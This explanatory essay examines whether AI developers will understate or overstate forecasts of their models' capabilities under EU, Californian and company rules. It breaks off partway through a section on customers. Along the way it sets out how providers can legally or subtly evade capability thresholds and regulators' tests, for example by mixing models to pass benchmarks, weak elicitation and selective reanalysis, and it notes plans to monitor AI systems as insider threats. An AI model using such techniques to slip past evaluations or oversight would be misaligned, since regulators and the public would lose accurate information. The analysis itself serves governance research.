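# Why AI developers might understate their own capability forecasts, and what pulls the other way

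## How a company's own forecast can bring legal duties

A capability forecast is an AI developer's prediction, made before it has trained or finished a model, of what that model will be able to do. Developers routinely make these forecasts for their own purposes, such as deciding how many chips to rent. Since 2023 the forecasts have started to matter to outsiders, because governments and the developers themselves have set thresholds of capability, computing power or risk at which a company must test more, guard its systems better or report to someone. Many of these duties begin when a model crosses the threshold, but some begin earlier, when the developer expects it to. A developer whose own forecast can trigger a duty has a reason to predict low. It also has investors, customers and recruits who respond well to high predictions, and forecasters who may just want to get the number right.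 People disagree about which of these pulls is strongest, and the answer depends first on what the rules ask a developer to predict.

### One planned training run

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single pieces of arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) calculate this total, called training compute, as C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the seconds they run, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed the run achieves. For an Nvidia H100 chip, the Commission's worked example uses a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 50%. Suppose a company plans to spend 20 days training a new language model on 10,000 H100s and wants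 to sell the model in Europe. On the Commission's figures, the run would use about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under the threshold. If the company's engineers assume 60% utilisation instead, the total is 1.03 × 10^25, a little over. The engineers could defend either assumption, but only the higher one brings legal duties.

This compute estimate mostly describes the company's own plans, since the company decides how many chips to book and for how long. The usage logs will show afterwards whether the figure was right.

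A capability forecast is a different sort of claim, about what the finished model will be able to do, such as score above 70% on a test of computer hacking or guide a novice through a difficult step in making a pathogen. Researchers often make these forecasts by scaling analysis, in which they train smaller models, fit a curve to the scores and extend it to larger models. The outcome depends partly on training techniques that the company may not have invented yet, and nobody can tell from a log whether the forecast was sensible when the company made it.

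A test result measures a model that already exists. It can also be wrong, notably through under-elicitation, where testers fail to draw out everything the model can do, but someone else can test the model again.

So a company can understate a compute estimate only a little and not for long, but it has much more room to understate a capability forecast. That is roughly why legislators prefer compute, which *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes as easy to count and hard to fake. Compute is not a very good stand-in for capability, as the European Commission concedes in its guidelines. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that first outlined California's approach, accepts thresholds in general as often imperfect but necessary tools.

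### The European Union

The Act's notification rule, as given on the European Commission's *Article 52* page in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, applies to providers, the companies that put models on the EU market under their own names. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". A company's own plans can therefore trigger the duty before the model meets the requirement. The Commission's guidelines reason that companies allocate compute well in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the requirement. The Commission therefore expects them to make this estimate before the large pre-training run starts. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

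If the estimate is over 10^25, the two-week notification period starts, and the company must report the figure to two significant digits along with its method. If the estimate is under, the company must keep monitoring its actual and expected usage, and notify as soon as it foresees crossing the threshold. The estimate may be off by up to 30% so long as it reflects the provider's best judgement. The company with 10,000 chips could therefore record its estimate of 8.5 × 10^24, end up at 1.1 × 10^25, and still have made an acceptable estimate, though it would have to notify once it foresaw crossing the threshold.

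Other counting rules can also decide whether a training run near the threshold falls above or below it. Compute used to generate synthetic training data counts if the data isn't publicly accessible, and this includes compute used for samples the company discarded. Compute used to train a larger parent model does not count toward a smaller model distilled from it. Compute used in failed experiments that only taught the engineers something doesn't count either. A planner who wants to stay under the threshold will know these rules, and using them is not cheating.

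A provider whose model is above the threshold has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure against theft. The European Commission publishes a list of these models, subject to protection of trade secrets, and can add a model that it learns about without being notified. Failing to notify can bring a fine, which Article 101 of the Act caps at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026.

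In EU law, a low capability forecast can directly help a provider avoid legal duties. If its model exceeds the compute threshold, the provider may still argue that the model won't match the most advanced ones and so doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider should support this argument with what it knows about the model's "achieved or anticipated capabilities", including forecast benchmark scores.

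The Commission has set fairly strict limits on this exemption. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. It cannot cite its safeguards as a reason for exemption, and the case gets harder to make the further the model's compute exceeds 10^25. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must still go back to it if the facts change substantially or the information turns out to be incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision. A provider that forecasts weak scores and then publishes strong ones gives the Commission evidence that its information was incorrect.

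*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary document, contains the fullest request for capability forecasts. It sets out one way to meet the systemic-risk duties, and companies that sign promise to follow it. Each signatory writes a safety framework, a policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. For each main risk, the framework must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The company must also estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts pooled with other companies, but it must state its assumptions and uncertainties. The company must send the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement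 arm, within five business days of the framework being confirmed.

Writing down a date does not by itself oblige the company to do anything on that date, but other parts of the Code base duties on what a company expects. If a company can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon be unacceptable, it must act before proceeding, for example by strengthening safeguards, doing another full risk assessment, or holding the model back. It must choose which attackers to defend against in light of its models' "current and expected capabilities", so a higher forecast can mean a more expensive security programme. It must also add a safety margin to its risk judgements that allows for gains in capability after the assessment and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. On this reading, a company with a record of underestimates should leave a wider margin.

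Signatories recognise that this work will "merit significant investment of time and resources", but they are given no estimate of the cost. A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. It also gives up some secrecy. Its report to the AI Office on each model includes the hidden instructions the model runs on, samples of its test transcripts, the techniques the company means to use over the next six months, and how its more advanced models may differ in capability. Outside evaluators usually get free access too, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. The AI Office has to keep what it receives confidential, but that may not be very reassuring to a company that guards its research plans.

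### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times Europe's. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold. The statute also counts compute that the developer "intends to use", so a company comes under the Act at the start of a training run if its planned compute is high enough. To know whether the Act applies, the company has to estimate compute but doesn't have to predict what the model will be able to do.

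Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days (24 hours if lives are at risk), and tell the employees who assess such risks about their whistleblower rights. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, update it at least once a year, set up an anonymous channel for internal reports, and send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million.

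The part of SB 53 most relevant to forecasts bars a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. The ban has an exception for a developer that spoke in good faith, so long as what it said was reasonable given the situation at the time. Suppose a company tells the public that its next model will not help anyone build a biological weapon, and the model turns out to help considerably. The exception probably protects the company if its forecasters had a decent argument at the time, but probably not if their internal estimate contradicted the public statement. It is unclear how a court would treat a company that chose whichever of several respectable methods gave the most comfortable forecast.

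New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test, as Rijo reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists Illinois's law, SB 315, among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired. There is no comparable federal law. A CNA explainer of September 2026 found no broad American requirement that developers disclose "alarming new capabilities" that have not yet caused concrete harm, let alone capabilities they only expect.

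As of late 2026, none of these laws attaches heavy duties to a capability forecast. The heavy duties in Europe and the lighter ones in California depend on compute, used or planned. The closest thing to an exception is the Code's rule about foreseeably unacceptable risk, which binds only companies that chose to sign. Those companies also set their own risk tiers and define what counts as acceptable.

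This could change in Europe without a new statute. The Commission can add benchmarks to the compute test by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and the two-week rule applies to any requirement that leads to the presumption of high capability. If the Commission added a benchmark score, a provider that knew its unfinished model would reach that score would presumably have to notify based on that forecast. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who drafted the Code urge the Commission to explore thresholds that include capability. They say they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would carry these duties, and warn that the 10^25 FLOP threshold may soon cover hundreds of models.

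### "Observe or expect"

Company policies tied obligations to forecasts before the law did. Under most of these policies, the developer mainly tests a model for dangerous capabilities and compares the scores with thresholds in its safety framework. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone beyond test results in the part of its Responsible Scaling Policy about AI systems that speed up AI research.

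*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the two ways of meeting that threshold. The first depends on a particular model, which must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, so that two years of ordinary progress happen in one. Research automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further if it continues. In November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met because it expected such a doubling.

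The trigger uses the word "expect" for a good reason. A benchmark trend shows faster progress only after the research that produced it is over, so, as Zinner points out, a company that waits for the trend will make its safety decision too late. But using a forecast means that the trigger rests on a good deal of judgement. To say that progress will double, Anthropic has to forecast its future models and estimate how fast progress would have been without significant help from AI, which nobody can observe. The wording Zinner quotes also gives no probability for "expect", so a company that puts the chance of a doubling at 45% could plausibly say that it does not expect one.

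Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and have AI search the records for threats from insiders, including the AI systems themselves. It also plans to do ambitious security research, assess systematically whether the models behave as intended, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. Zinner gives no cost for any of these plans. The policy also contains more demanding recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

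SB 53 makes some company policies enforceable, since a large developer that fails to comply with the framework it publishes under the Act faces a penalty of up to $1 million. Without such a law, no regulator would enforce a policy merely because the company published it. If a company wrote "observe or expect" into its framework, its own expectation could trigger legal duties, though it could remove the words at the next annual update.

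### Understating and honest error

A developer understates a forecast when it gives a lower one than its own evidence supports. It could simply lie, but it is more likely to choose, from defensible assumptions, the ones that give the convenient answer. For example, it might assume 50% utilisation instead of 60%, or use a scaling curve that leaves out the gains from training techniques still in development. Honest error, by contrast, comes from uncertainty and is as likely to be too high as too low.

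Someone who sees only the published forecast and the outcome cannot tell from a single case whether a developer reported its forecast honestly or understated it. Suppose two developers each announce that they do not expect their next model to cross a threshold, and both models cross it. Their public records are the same, but the first company's forecasters had put the chance at 30%, while the second's had put it at 80% and a manager preferred a lower number.

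One forecast that turns out too low is weak evidence that a developer is understating. If an honest developer's misses are low half the time, and an understating developer's are low nine times in ten (an invented figure), then a given miss is 1.8 times as likely to be low if the developer is understating. An observer who started at even odds should then put the probability of understatement at about 64%. If nine of ten misses were low, the odds would be about 40 to 1.

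Even that figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the misses as independent. If a new training method makes every model in a given year better than anyone predicted, ten honest developers will all forecast too low, and it is a mistake to count them as ten separate cases. A developer's forecasting method may also run low without any intent to mislead, and the developer may never fix it. The first few misses are honest error. Once the company has seen the pattern in its own figures, its evidence supports a higher forecast, and if it keeps publishing the low one, it is understating, whether or not anyone there decided to.

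Comparing the private estimate with the public one would distinguish the cases, but regulators rarely have the private estimate. SB 53 protects employees who assess these risks if they report a violation of the Act, and lets them sue over retaliation. In California at least, the people most likely to have seen both estimates therefore have some legal protection for reporting a discrepancy.

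## The case that developers will understate

In the simplest argument for low forecasts, the forecast is a business decision. Suppose a rule imposes duties on a developer as soon as it expects its next model to cross a capability threshold. The developer has to pay to comply if it declares that expectation, but might never have to pay anything if it stays silent.

### The price of declaring and the price of silence

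Call the cost of declaring C. It covers the testing, security and staff that the duties require, and the developer pays it for certain. Silence costs money only if the model crosses the threshold and a regulator then finds the miss and judges the forecast to have been unreasonable. Let p be the developer's private probability that its model will cross, q the chance that a regulator finds a miss and judges it unreasonable, and F the penalty. The expected cost of silence is p × q × F, so a developer that cares only about money declares only if

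p × q × F > C, or equivalently p > C / (q × F).

Suppose C is $50 million, q is 0.2 and F is $500 million. Then q × F is $100 million, so the developer declares only if it puts the chance of crossing above 0.5. If F is California's cap of $1 million per violation, the developer never declares, because even certain punishment would cost far less than complying. If F is Europe's maximum of 3% of turnover, a developer with $40 billion in turnover faces a $1.2 billion penalty and declares if it puts that chance above about 0.21. Neither jurisdiction yet fines a company merely because its capability forecast proved too low, so these penalties only illustrate possible sizes for F.

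The table gives the probability above which the developer declares when C is $50 million.

| Penalty (F) | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | never | never | never |
| $500 million | 0.50 | never | never |
| $1.2 billion | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

The developer in the first example declares exactly when it thinks crossing is more likely than not, which is what most people would take "expects to cross" to mean. But if a regulator would catch and condemn one miss in ten instead of one in five, the same developer stays silent even when it is sure its model will cross. Even the largest fine in the table stops working if q falls to about 0.04. So the argument depends much more on q being low than on developers being unusually greedy.

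It also depends on C, which includes more than the direct cost of compliance. *AI Model Registries* (2024), which proposes that governments keep lists of advanced models, argues that developers have reason to avoid reporting because it takes time and may invite further regulation. Reporting can also create legal trouble. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) gives the example of a tester who may commit a crime by confirming that a model can design a controlled substance. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests protecting companies from liability for what they disclose, because fear of legal exposure makes them reluctant to report. These arguments come from people who design reporting schemes, and none of them measures how strong the reluctance is, but they make it plausible that a company would estimate C to be higher than the direct cost of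 compliance.

### Why regulators would rarely punish a low forecast

There is no agreed method for forecasting what an unfinished model will be able to do, so it is hard to call any particular forecast unreasonable. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers' safety plans try to anticipate danger. The developer picks a dangerous ability, works out which lesser abilities should appear first, designs test tasks for those, and takes precautions or stops if a model can do the tasks.

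This works only if the precursors must come first, and if the gap in compute between them and the dangerous ability is large enough for testers to notice the precursors first. The developer must also track everything that makes its models better, including changes in data and algorithms, and know how these inputs affect the models' abilities. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers cannot currently justify several of these assumptions, and that forecasters have no track record to rely on. They quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who said that until the company trains a model, predicting its abilities is "like a fun guessing game for us". To punish a developer for a bad forecast, a regulator has to show what a good one would have been.

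A single forecast that turns out too low proves little, so a regulator could wait for a long run of them, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that there may not be many generations of models before one is dangerous.

The evidence that could settle whether a developer is understating its forecasts is mostly inside the company. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) begin their mathematical analysis of AI rules, *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, with this problem. A provider knows its data, its model's internals and its training methods, while a regulator typically sees only how the model behaves on a limited sample of tests. They show that a strategic provider can sometimes exploit even well-meant tests.

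If a rule requires at least 70% on each of two quality tests, a model that scores 90% and 60% fails, and so does one that scores 60% and 90%. A provider that sends each user to one of the two models at random averages 75% on both tests and passes, though it has improved neither model. Singh and colleagues write about standards, such as accuracy or fairness, for systems that already exist. A regulator judging a forecast has less evidence, because there is no finished model to test when the developer makes the forecast.

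Even the regulator's compute figures come from the company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that none of the three jurisdictions it compares has an independent technical way to verify that companies report training compute accurately or disclose all the relevant runs. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also discusses how difficult it is to verify declared and undeclared training runs.

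Outside testers see more, but only if companies give them access. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), safety testing before release depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, and one interviewee said that testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". A tester who needs the company's permission is badly placed to tell a regulator that the company's forecast was unreasonable.

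Anthropic gives METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, about as much access as any outsider currently gets. It shared benchmark scores for unreleased models and let METR interview researchers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that outsiders have difficulty getting a strong sense of how fast research is moving inside the companies. He also accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. That is a respectable reason for secrecy, but the secrecy also keeps q low.

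### Judgement without lying

The calculation above assumes that the developer knows its p and decides whether to reveal it. Real forecasters arrive at p through a series of choices, so a company can lower its forecast substantially without anyone saying anything false.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) shows that developers have quite a lot of room to understate even compute, which should be the hardest figure to understate because it only requires counting. A developer may train a large "teacher" model and use its outputs to train a smaller one, or train several versions and release the best. If the developer counts only the final run of the released model, the total can be far below what the project used.

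Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose makers reported direct development costs of under $6 million. Casper and colleagues say the project relied heavily on a more powerful teacher model, R1, and that the reported figure left out R1's training. The example shows how much a narrow count can omit. It doesn't show that DeepSeek was dodging a rule, because the company wasn't filing the figure with a regulator.

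Casper and colleagues propose counting everything the developer spends on a project, including the teacher model and discarded versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommended counting only the end-to-end training run and leaving out discarded branches and repeated computations. The European Commission's guidelines partly match the Forum's recommendation, since they leave out some failed experiments.

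Casper and colleagues also identify gaps that better definitions would only partly close:

- A developer could release a half-finished model openly and then treat it as a free public resource when it builds the finished one. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months.
- A developer could label work as safety research, which they think rules should exempt so as not to discourage it, when the work also makes the model more capable.
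- A developer could move spending between machine-generated data, which uses a lot of compute and little money, and human-written data, which costs money and uses no compute. They therefore recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute.

They accept that some grey areas will remain, such as basic research that later feeds into a model. They call exploiting such gaps "creative compliance" and expect developers to have a strong incentive to do it under loose rules.

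Capability forecasts have the same problem in a worse form, partly because it can be unclear which model a forecast covers. A company may derive many products from one base model, and Casper and colleagues note that two models separated by a little extra training often, but not always, behave alike. A forecast about "the next model" could refer to the base model or to a much stronger version released six months later with better tools. The EU's threshold for treating an outside company that modifies a model as a new provider is fairly high. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A much smaller modification could still affect capability.

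The forecaster also has to assume how much the model will improve after its main training run. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that during 2025 the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25%. They attribute that year's gains largely to better training techniques, especially for reasoning, and not to larger training runs. A forecaster who used the standard method of extending the old curve of scores against training compute would have predicted far too low a score.

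Some improvement comes later still, when the model is used. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways a developer can reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training-compute threshold, one of which is to let the model use much more compute when it answers. It found that none of the threshold rules it compared imposes any duty based on this compute. A forecast that assumes normal use will be too low if customers can pay for the model to think longer.

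Next, the forecaster chooses tests to stand for the capability, because a company cannot directly measure something like whether a model can help with a serious cyberattack. The forecaster also has to assume a type of user. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that industry thresholds often fail to say whether they mean an attack by a novice or by an expert, and warns that companies may underestimate the risk if they do not account for expert attackers. Most company frameworks also compare a new model with existing AI systems rather than with what people can do without AI. A new model may then look like a small advance even if a series of small advances has already brought models most of the way to the threshold.

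Weak testing also pushes forecasts down. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post about company safety testing, says companies sometimes fail to give the model crucial tools, or score it as failing because it gave up early or formatted its answer wrongly. Forecasts extrapolated from such scores will be too low.

A company can also choose which date its forecast covers. It could honestly say that it doesn't expect its next model to cross a threshold, while expecting the one after that to cross it four months later. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) lists what a forecast would have to specify before anyone could score it properly: the release it is conditional on, the outcome and how severe it must be, the deadline, the places and people covered, and how much of the outcome the model must have caused. Abaluck,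 an economist, proposes that outside forecasting systems make such forecasts with access to the companies' code and research notes, partly because companies don't bear the full cost of a disaster. Company forecasts are seldom nearly this detailed, and whoever drafts one can interpret any missing item in the way that gives the lowest forecast.

A made-up forecast shows how these choices add up. Suppose a company must declare if it expects its next model to score above 70% on a hacking test. Its scaling curve predicts 64%. The forecasters think later training will add 4 to 12 points, most likely 8, and that better tools will add about 3. Their central estimate is 64 + 8 + 3 = 75%. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, the chance of a score above 70% is about 73%.

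Suppose the official forecast uses the low end of the range for later training and ignores tools because the company hasn't finished building them. The central estimate becomes 64 + 4 = 68%, and the chance of a score above 70% falls to about 40%. A sensible person could defend every number in this second forecast at a hearing. But the company has still understated its forecast, because its staff thought a gain of 8 points more likely than 4 and expected the tools to work.

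### How a company talks itself down

A company may understate its forecasts without anyone deciding to. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to scrutinise unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, and so to believe what one would like to believe. In an organisation, it can happen through steps that each look like good practice. For example, a senior researcher rechecks a forecast that would bring duties costing $50 million, and the legal team asks whether the evidence supports its high end, while a forecast that brings no duties goes into the file without either check.

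Suppose an honest analysis of a borderline model would land above the threshold half the time. The company accepts every result below the threshold, but reruns every analysis that lands above it and treats the second answer as final. If the two analyses are independent, the official forecast will be above the threshold only a quarter of the time. In practice the second analysis would reuse much of the same data, so the shift would be smaller. The shift can occur even though the researchers are careful and truthful throughout, and even though it is sensible to double-check a result with serious consequences.

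*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) makes a similar argument about how companies test finished models. It attributes safety failures to organisational structure and incentives rather than individual incompetence. It argues that companies design tests to confirm that a product is ready to launch, and that competition leaves less time to find faults. The paper supports this diagnosis by comparison with other industries and does not measure bias in any AI company.

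AI companies also had a reason to welcome low scores. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, from January 2025, described how companies had justified releases for the previous two years by showing that their models could not do dangerous things. A low score meant that the launch could go ahead, and few people on a product team would then have asked testers to try harder.

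If motivated reasoning is common, it is worse for regulators than deliberate understatement, because it lowers p, the company's own estimate. In the made-up forecast, a company that privately believes 73% faces an expected penalty of $73 million, using the first example's q of 0.2 and F of $500 million. That is more than the $50 million cost of declaring, so the company declares. If its staff sincerely convince themselves that the figure is 40%, the expected penalty falls to $40 million and the company stays silent. A large enough fine would still make it declare, but no fine would work if the staff had convinced themselves that there was no risk.

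### Rivals who stay silent

If a developer declares and its competitors don't, it bears costs and delays that they avoid, and it may lose some customers to them.

Suppose two developers each have a 73% chance of crossing, so that silence costs each an expected $73 million, while declaring costs $50 million. Suppose also that if only one declares, $30 million of business moves to the silent one. If its rival declares, a developer loses $50 million by declaring too but only $43 million by staying silent, because it gains some of the rival's business. If its rival stays silent, it loses $80 million by declaring and $73 million by staying silent. Each does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so both stay silent and lose an expected $73 million each, when they would have lost $50 million each if both had declared.

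This is a prisoner's dilemma, and developers describe their position in similar terms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem", since the overall risk depends on many developers. It also argues that company thresholds are often incomparable or impossible to audit, so a company can justify a fast release while claiming safety commitments similar to its competitors'. A candid developer can't easily show customers that a rival with a reassuring forecast is in the same position.

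*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research institute GovAI, reports that several safety frameworks allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. The reasoning is that another such model would add little to the existing risk. A developer that understates its forecast and releases a model with weak safeguards could therefore give its rivals grounds to weaken their own.

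The competitive argument is weaker for rules based on compute, because rivals training models of similar size have the same duties whatever they forecast. It is strongest where each company's own judgement triggers the duties. The argument also weakens if companies expect to deal with each other for years, since rivals can later retaliate against a firm that stays silent now. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) makes this distinction between one-off and repeated games, and notes that a sudden leap in AI capability would make responsible development more like a one-off game. Developers who think the next model or two could decide the race have less reason to worry about what their rivals will do afterwards.

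### Where the argument is weakest

The calculation treats C as fixed, though AI may well reduce it. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* that future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply, including running safety tests, searching other models for weaknesses, handling much of the cybersecurity work, filing reports and corresponding with regulators. With the first example's q and F, a drop in C from $50 million to $20 million would lower the break-even probability from 0.5 to 0.2, and the developer would then declare in many cases where it thought crossing unlikely.

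O'Keefe and Frazier make a modest claim, with exceptions. AI agents cannot guard a data centre, replace tests that need human participants, or shorten a waiting period that the law fixes at six months. Automation also would not reduce the business that a company loses by revealing its plans, which might be the larger part of C. Duties that begin with a forecast start before the new model exists, so the developer would have to automate them with the previous generation. With a $1 million penalty and q at 0.2, even a developer certain of crossing would declare only if C fell below $200,000.

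A more basic problem is that silence doesn't always avoid C. Under many rules, the duties begin once the model crosses, whether or not the developer declared, so a silent developer whose model crosses still pays C later. In that case silence costs p × C + p × q × F, and the developer declares if p is above C / (C + q × F). The break-even probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.33 in the first example, and from 0.21 to 0.17 in the one with a $1.2 billion fine. The $1 million cap still gives developers almost no reason to declare, because they would have to be more than 99.6% sure of crossing. How much of C a developer avoids by staying silent depends on how quickly anyone notices that its model has crossed, and on how much it gains from the delay. A few months without the duties could be worth a great deal to a company in a close race, or very little if most of the work is testing it would do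 anyway.

The calculation also assumes that q stays the same from one forecast to the next. A regulator that has seen a developer forecast too low five times will examine the sixth forecast more closely, so a company that expects to make many forecasts has some reason to protect its record.

F is also limited to the fine. A company caught understating its forecasts could lose the trust of regulators and its own staff, and that risk would make understating less attractive.

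The calculation also leaves out any benefit from declaring. If announcing a powerful new model brought the developer $30 million in investment or sales, the net cost of declaring in the first example would fall to $20 million and the break-even probability to 0.2. If the announcement were worth more than $50 million, the developer would gain by declaring even when it thought its model had almost no chance of crossing.

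## The case that developers will overstate

The opposite view is that capability forecasts will lean high because developers gain by declaring strong capabilities. AI companies sell shares, hire from a small pool of researchers, compete for customers and bid for government work. If any of these audiences favors a company whose next model sounds powerful, the company has a reason to give a higher forecast than its own evidence supports.

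### Adding the publicity gain

Call the publicity gain H. It is the money a developer earns from investors, recruits, customers or governments because its declaration makes it look more capable. The developer now declares if

p × q × F + H > C, or equivalently p > (C − H) / (q × F).

In the first example, an H of $30 million lowers the cutoff to 0.2, so a developer declares that it expects to cross even if it puts the chance at only 25%. If H is $80 million, even a developer that is sure its model will fall short nets $30 million by declaring.

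The table gives the cutoff when C is $50 million and the penalty is $500 million.

| Publicity gain (H) | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | never | never |
| $30 million | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| $80 million | always | always | always |

If H is $80 million, the regulator's competence makes no difference. Even a weak regulator would receive plenty of declarations, though many would be false alarms.

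Competition can also push forecasts up. Suppose two developers each put the chance of crossing at 30%, so silence costs each an expected $30 million. If only one declares, $30 million of business moves to it, because customers want the strongest model. Each developer then does better by declaring, whatever its rival does. It loses $20 million instead of $30 million if the rival is silent, and $50 million instead of $60 million if the rival declares. Both therefore declare and lose $50 million each, when they would have lost $30 million each if both had stayed silent. This is the earlier prisoner's dilemma with the business moving the other way. Which version is right depends on whether customers reward capability or dislike the restrictions that come with it.

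H could easily be large. Clubic's *Anthropic valorisée à 800 milliards*, a French report from spring 2026, said that Anthropic hoped to raise more than $60 billion by selling shares to the public. At that size, a 1% higher price brings in another $600 million, twelve times the compliance cost in the example. So the argument depends on there being some effect on investors, but a small one is enough.

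### Investors

Investors who buy shares in an AI company at today's prices are mostly paying for future profits, which depend on models the company hasn't built yet. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it called too dangerous to release to the public. A week later, Bloomberg reported that investors were offering to invest at a valuation of about $800 billion.

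Clubic treats Mythos as central to that interest but offers no evidence for this. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Valuation Could Hit $800 Billion With New Funding* (2026), which summarises the Bloomberg report, mentions fast-growing revenue instead. Dagens PS's *Anthropic värderas till 800 miljarder dollar* quotes Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, who also thinks the valuation is due more to the product than to the values Anthropic wants to project.

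Clubic's own figures support the simpler explanation that Anthropic's valuation rose because its revenue did. Annualised revenue was about $14 billion in February and $30 billion in early April, and the valuation was about 27 times revenue both times. If investors had paid a large premium for Mythos, that multiple should have risen. Mythos may instead have kept the multiple from falling, as multiples often do when a company grows. Either way, the episode is weak evidence that alarming announcements raise valuations.

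The spending commitments are better evidence that high forecasts matter to investors. On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the American public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI by 2029. The SpaceXAI payments reach about $37 billion a year once all the capacity arrives.

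Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September was $35 billion, according to the blogger Zvi's close reading of the filing. He counts roughly $800 billion in total compute commitments. The Wall Street Journal, which he quotes, puts the cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of them impossible to cancel. Anthropic can't pay these bills unless its future models earn far more than its present ones. It still sold its shares in November, at $83 each. In *Anthropic*, a profile for Open magazine, Singh equates that price to a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

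Contracts like these suggest that a company sincerely expects powerful models, because it is betting its own money on its forecast. They also give it a strong reason not to lower the forecast later, when lenders and shareholders are relying on it. So the contracts can support either the view that Anthropic is honest or the view that it is exaggerating.

Investors don't necessarily value every kind of capability. A forecast that a model will write most of a company's software is worth money to shareholders, but a forecast that it will help a novice make a pathogen is worth nothing to them and suggests legal risk. Zvi reads Anthropic as having told investors that its core plan is to have AI do the work of building better AI, and that it would otherwise lose to its rivals, while playing down the danger "quite a lot". Automated research and hacking are the areas where a capability that developers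 boast about to investors is most likely to also cross a threshold that triggers legal obligations.

### Customers and recruits

Customers have a reason to pay more for a stronger model, and companies charge more for one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI charges two and a half times as much for GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September 2026, as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's launch page carries praise from executives at four companies that use OpenAI's models, including the trading firm Jane Street.

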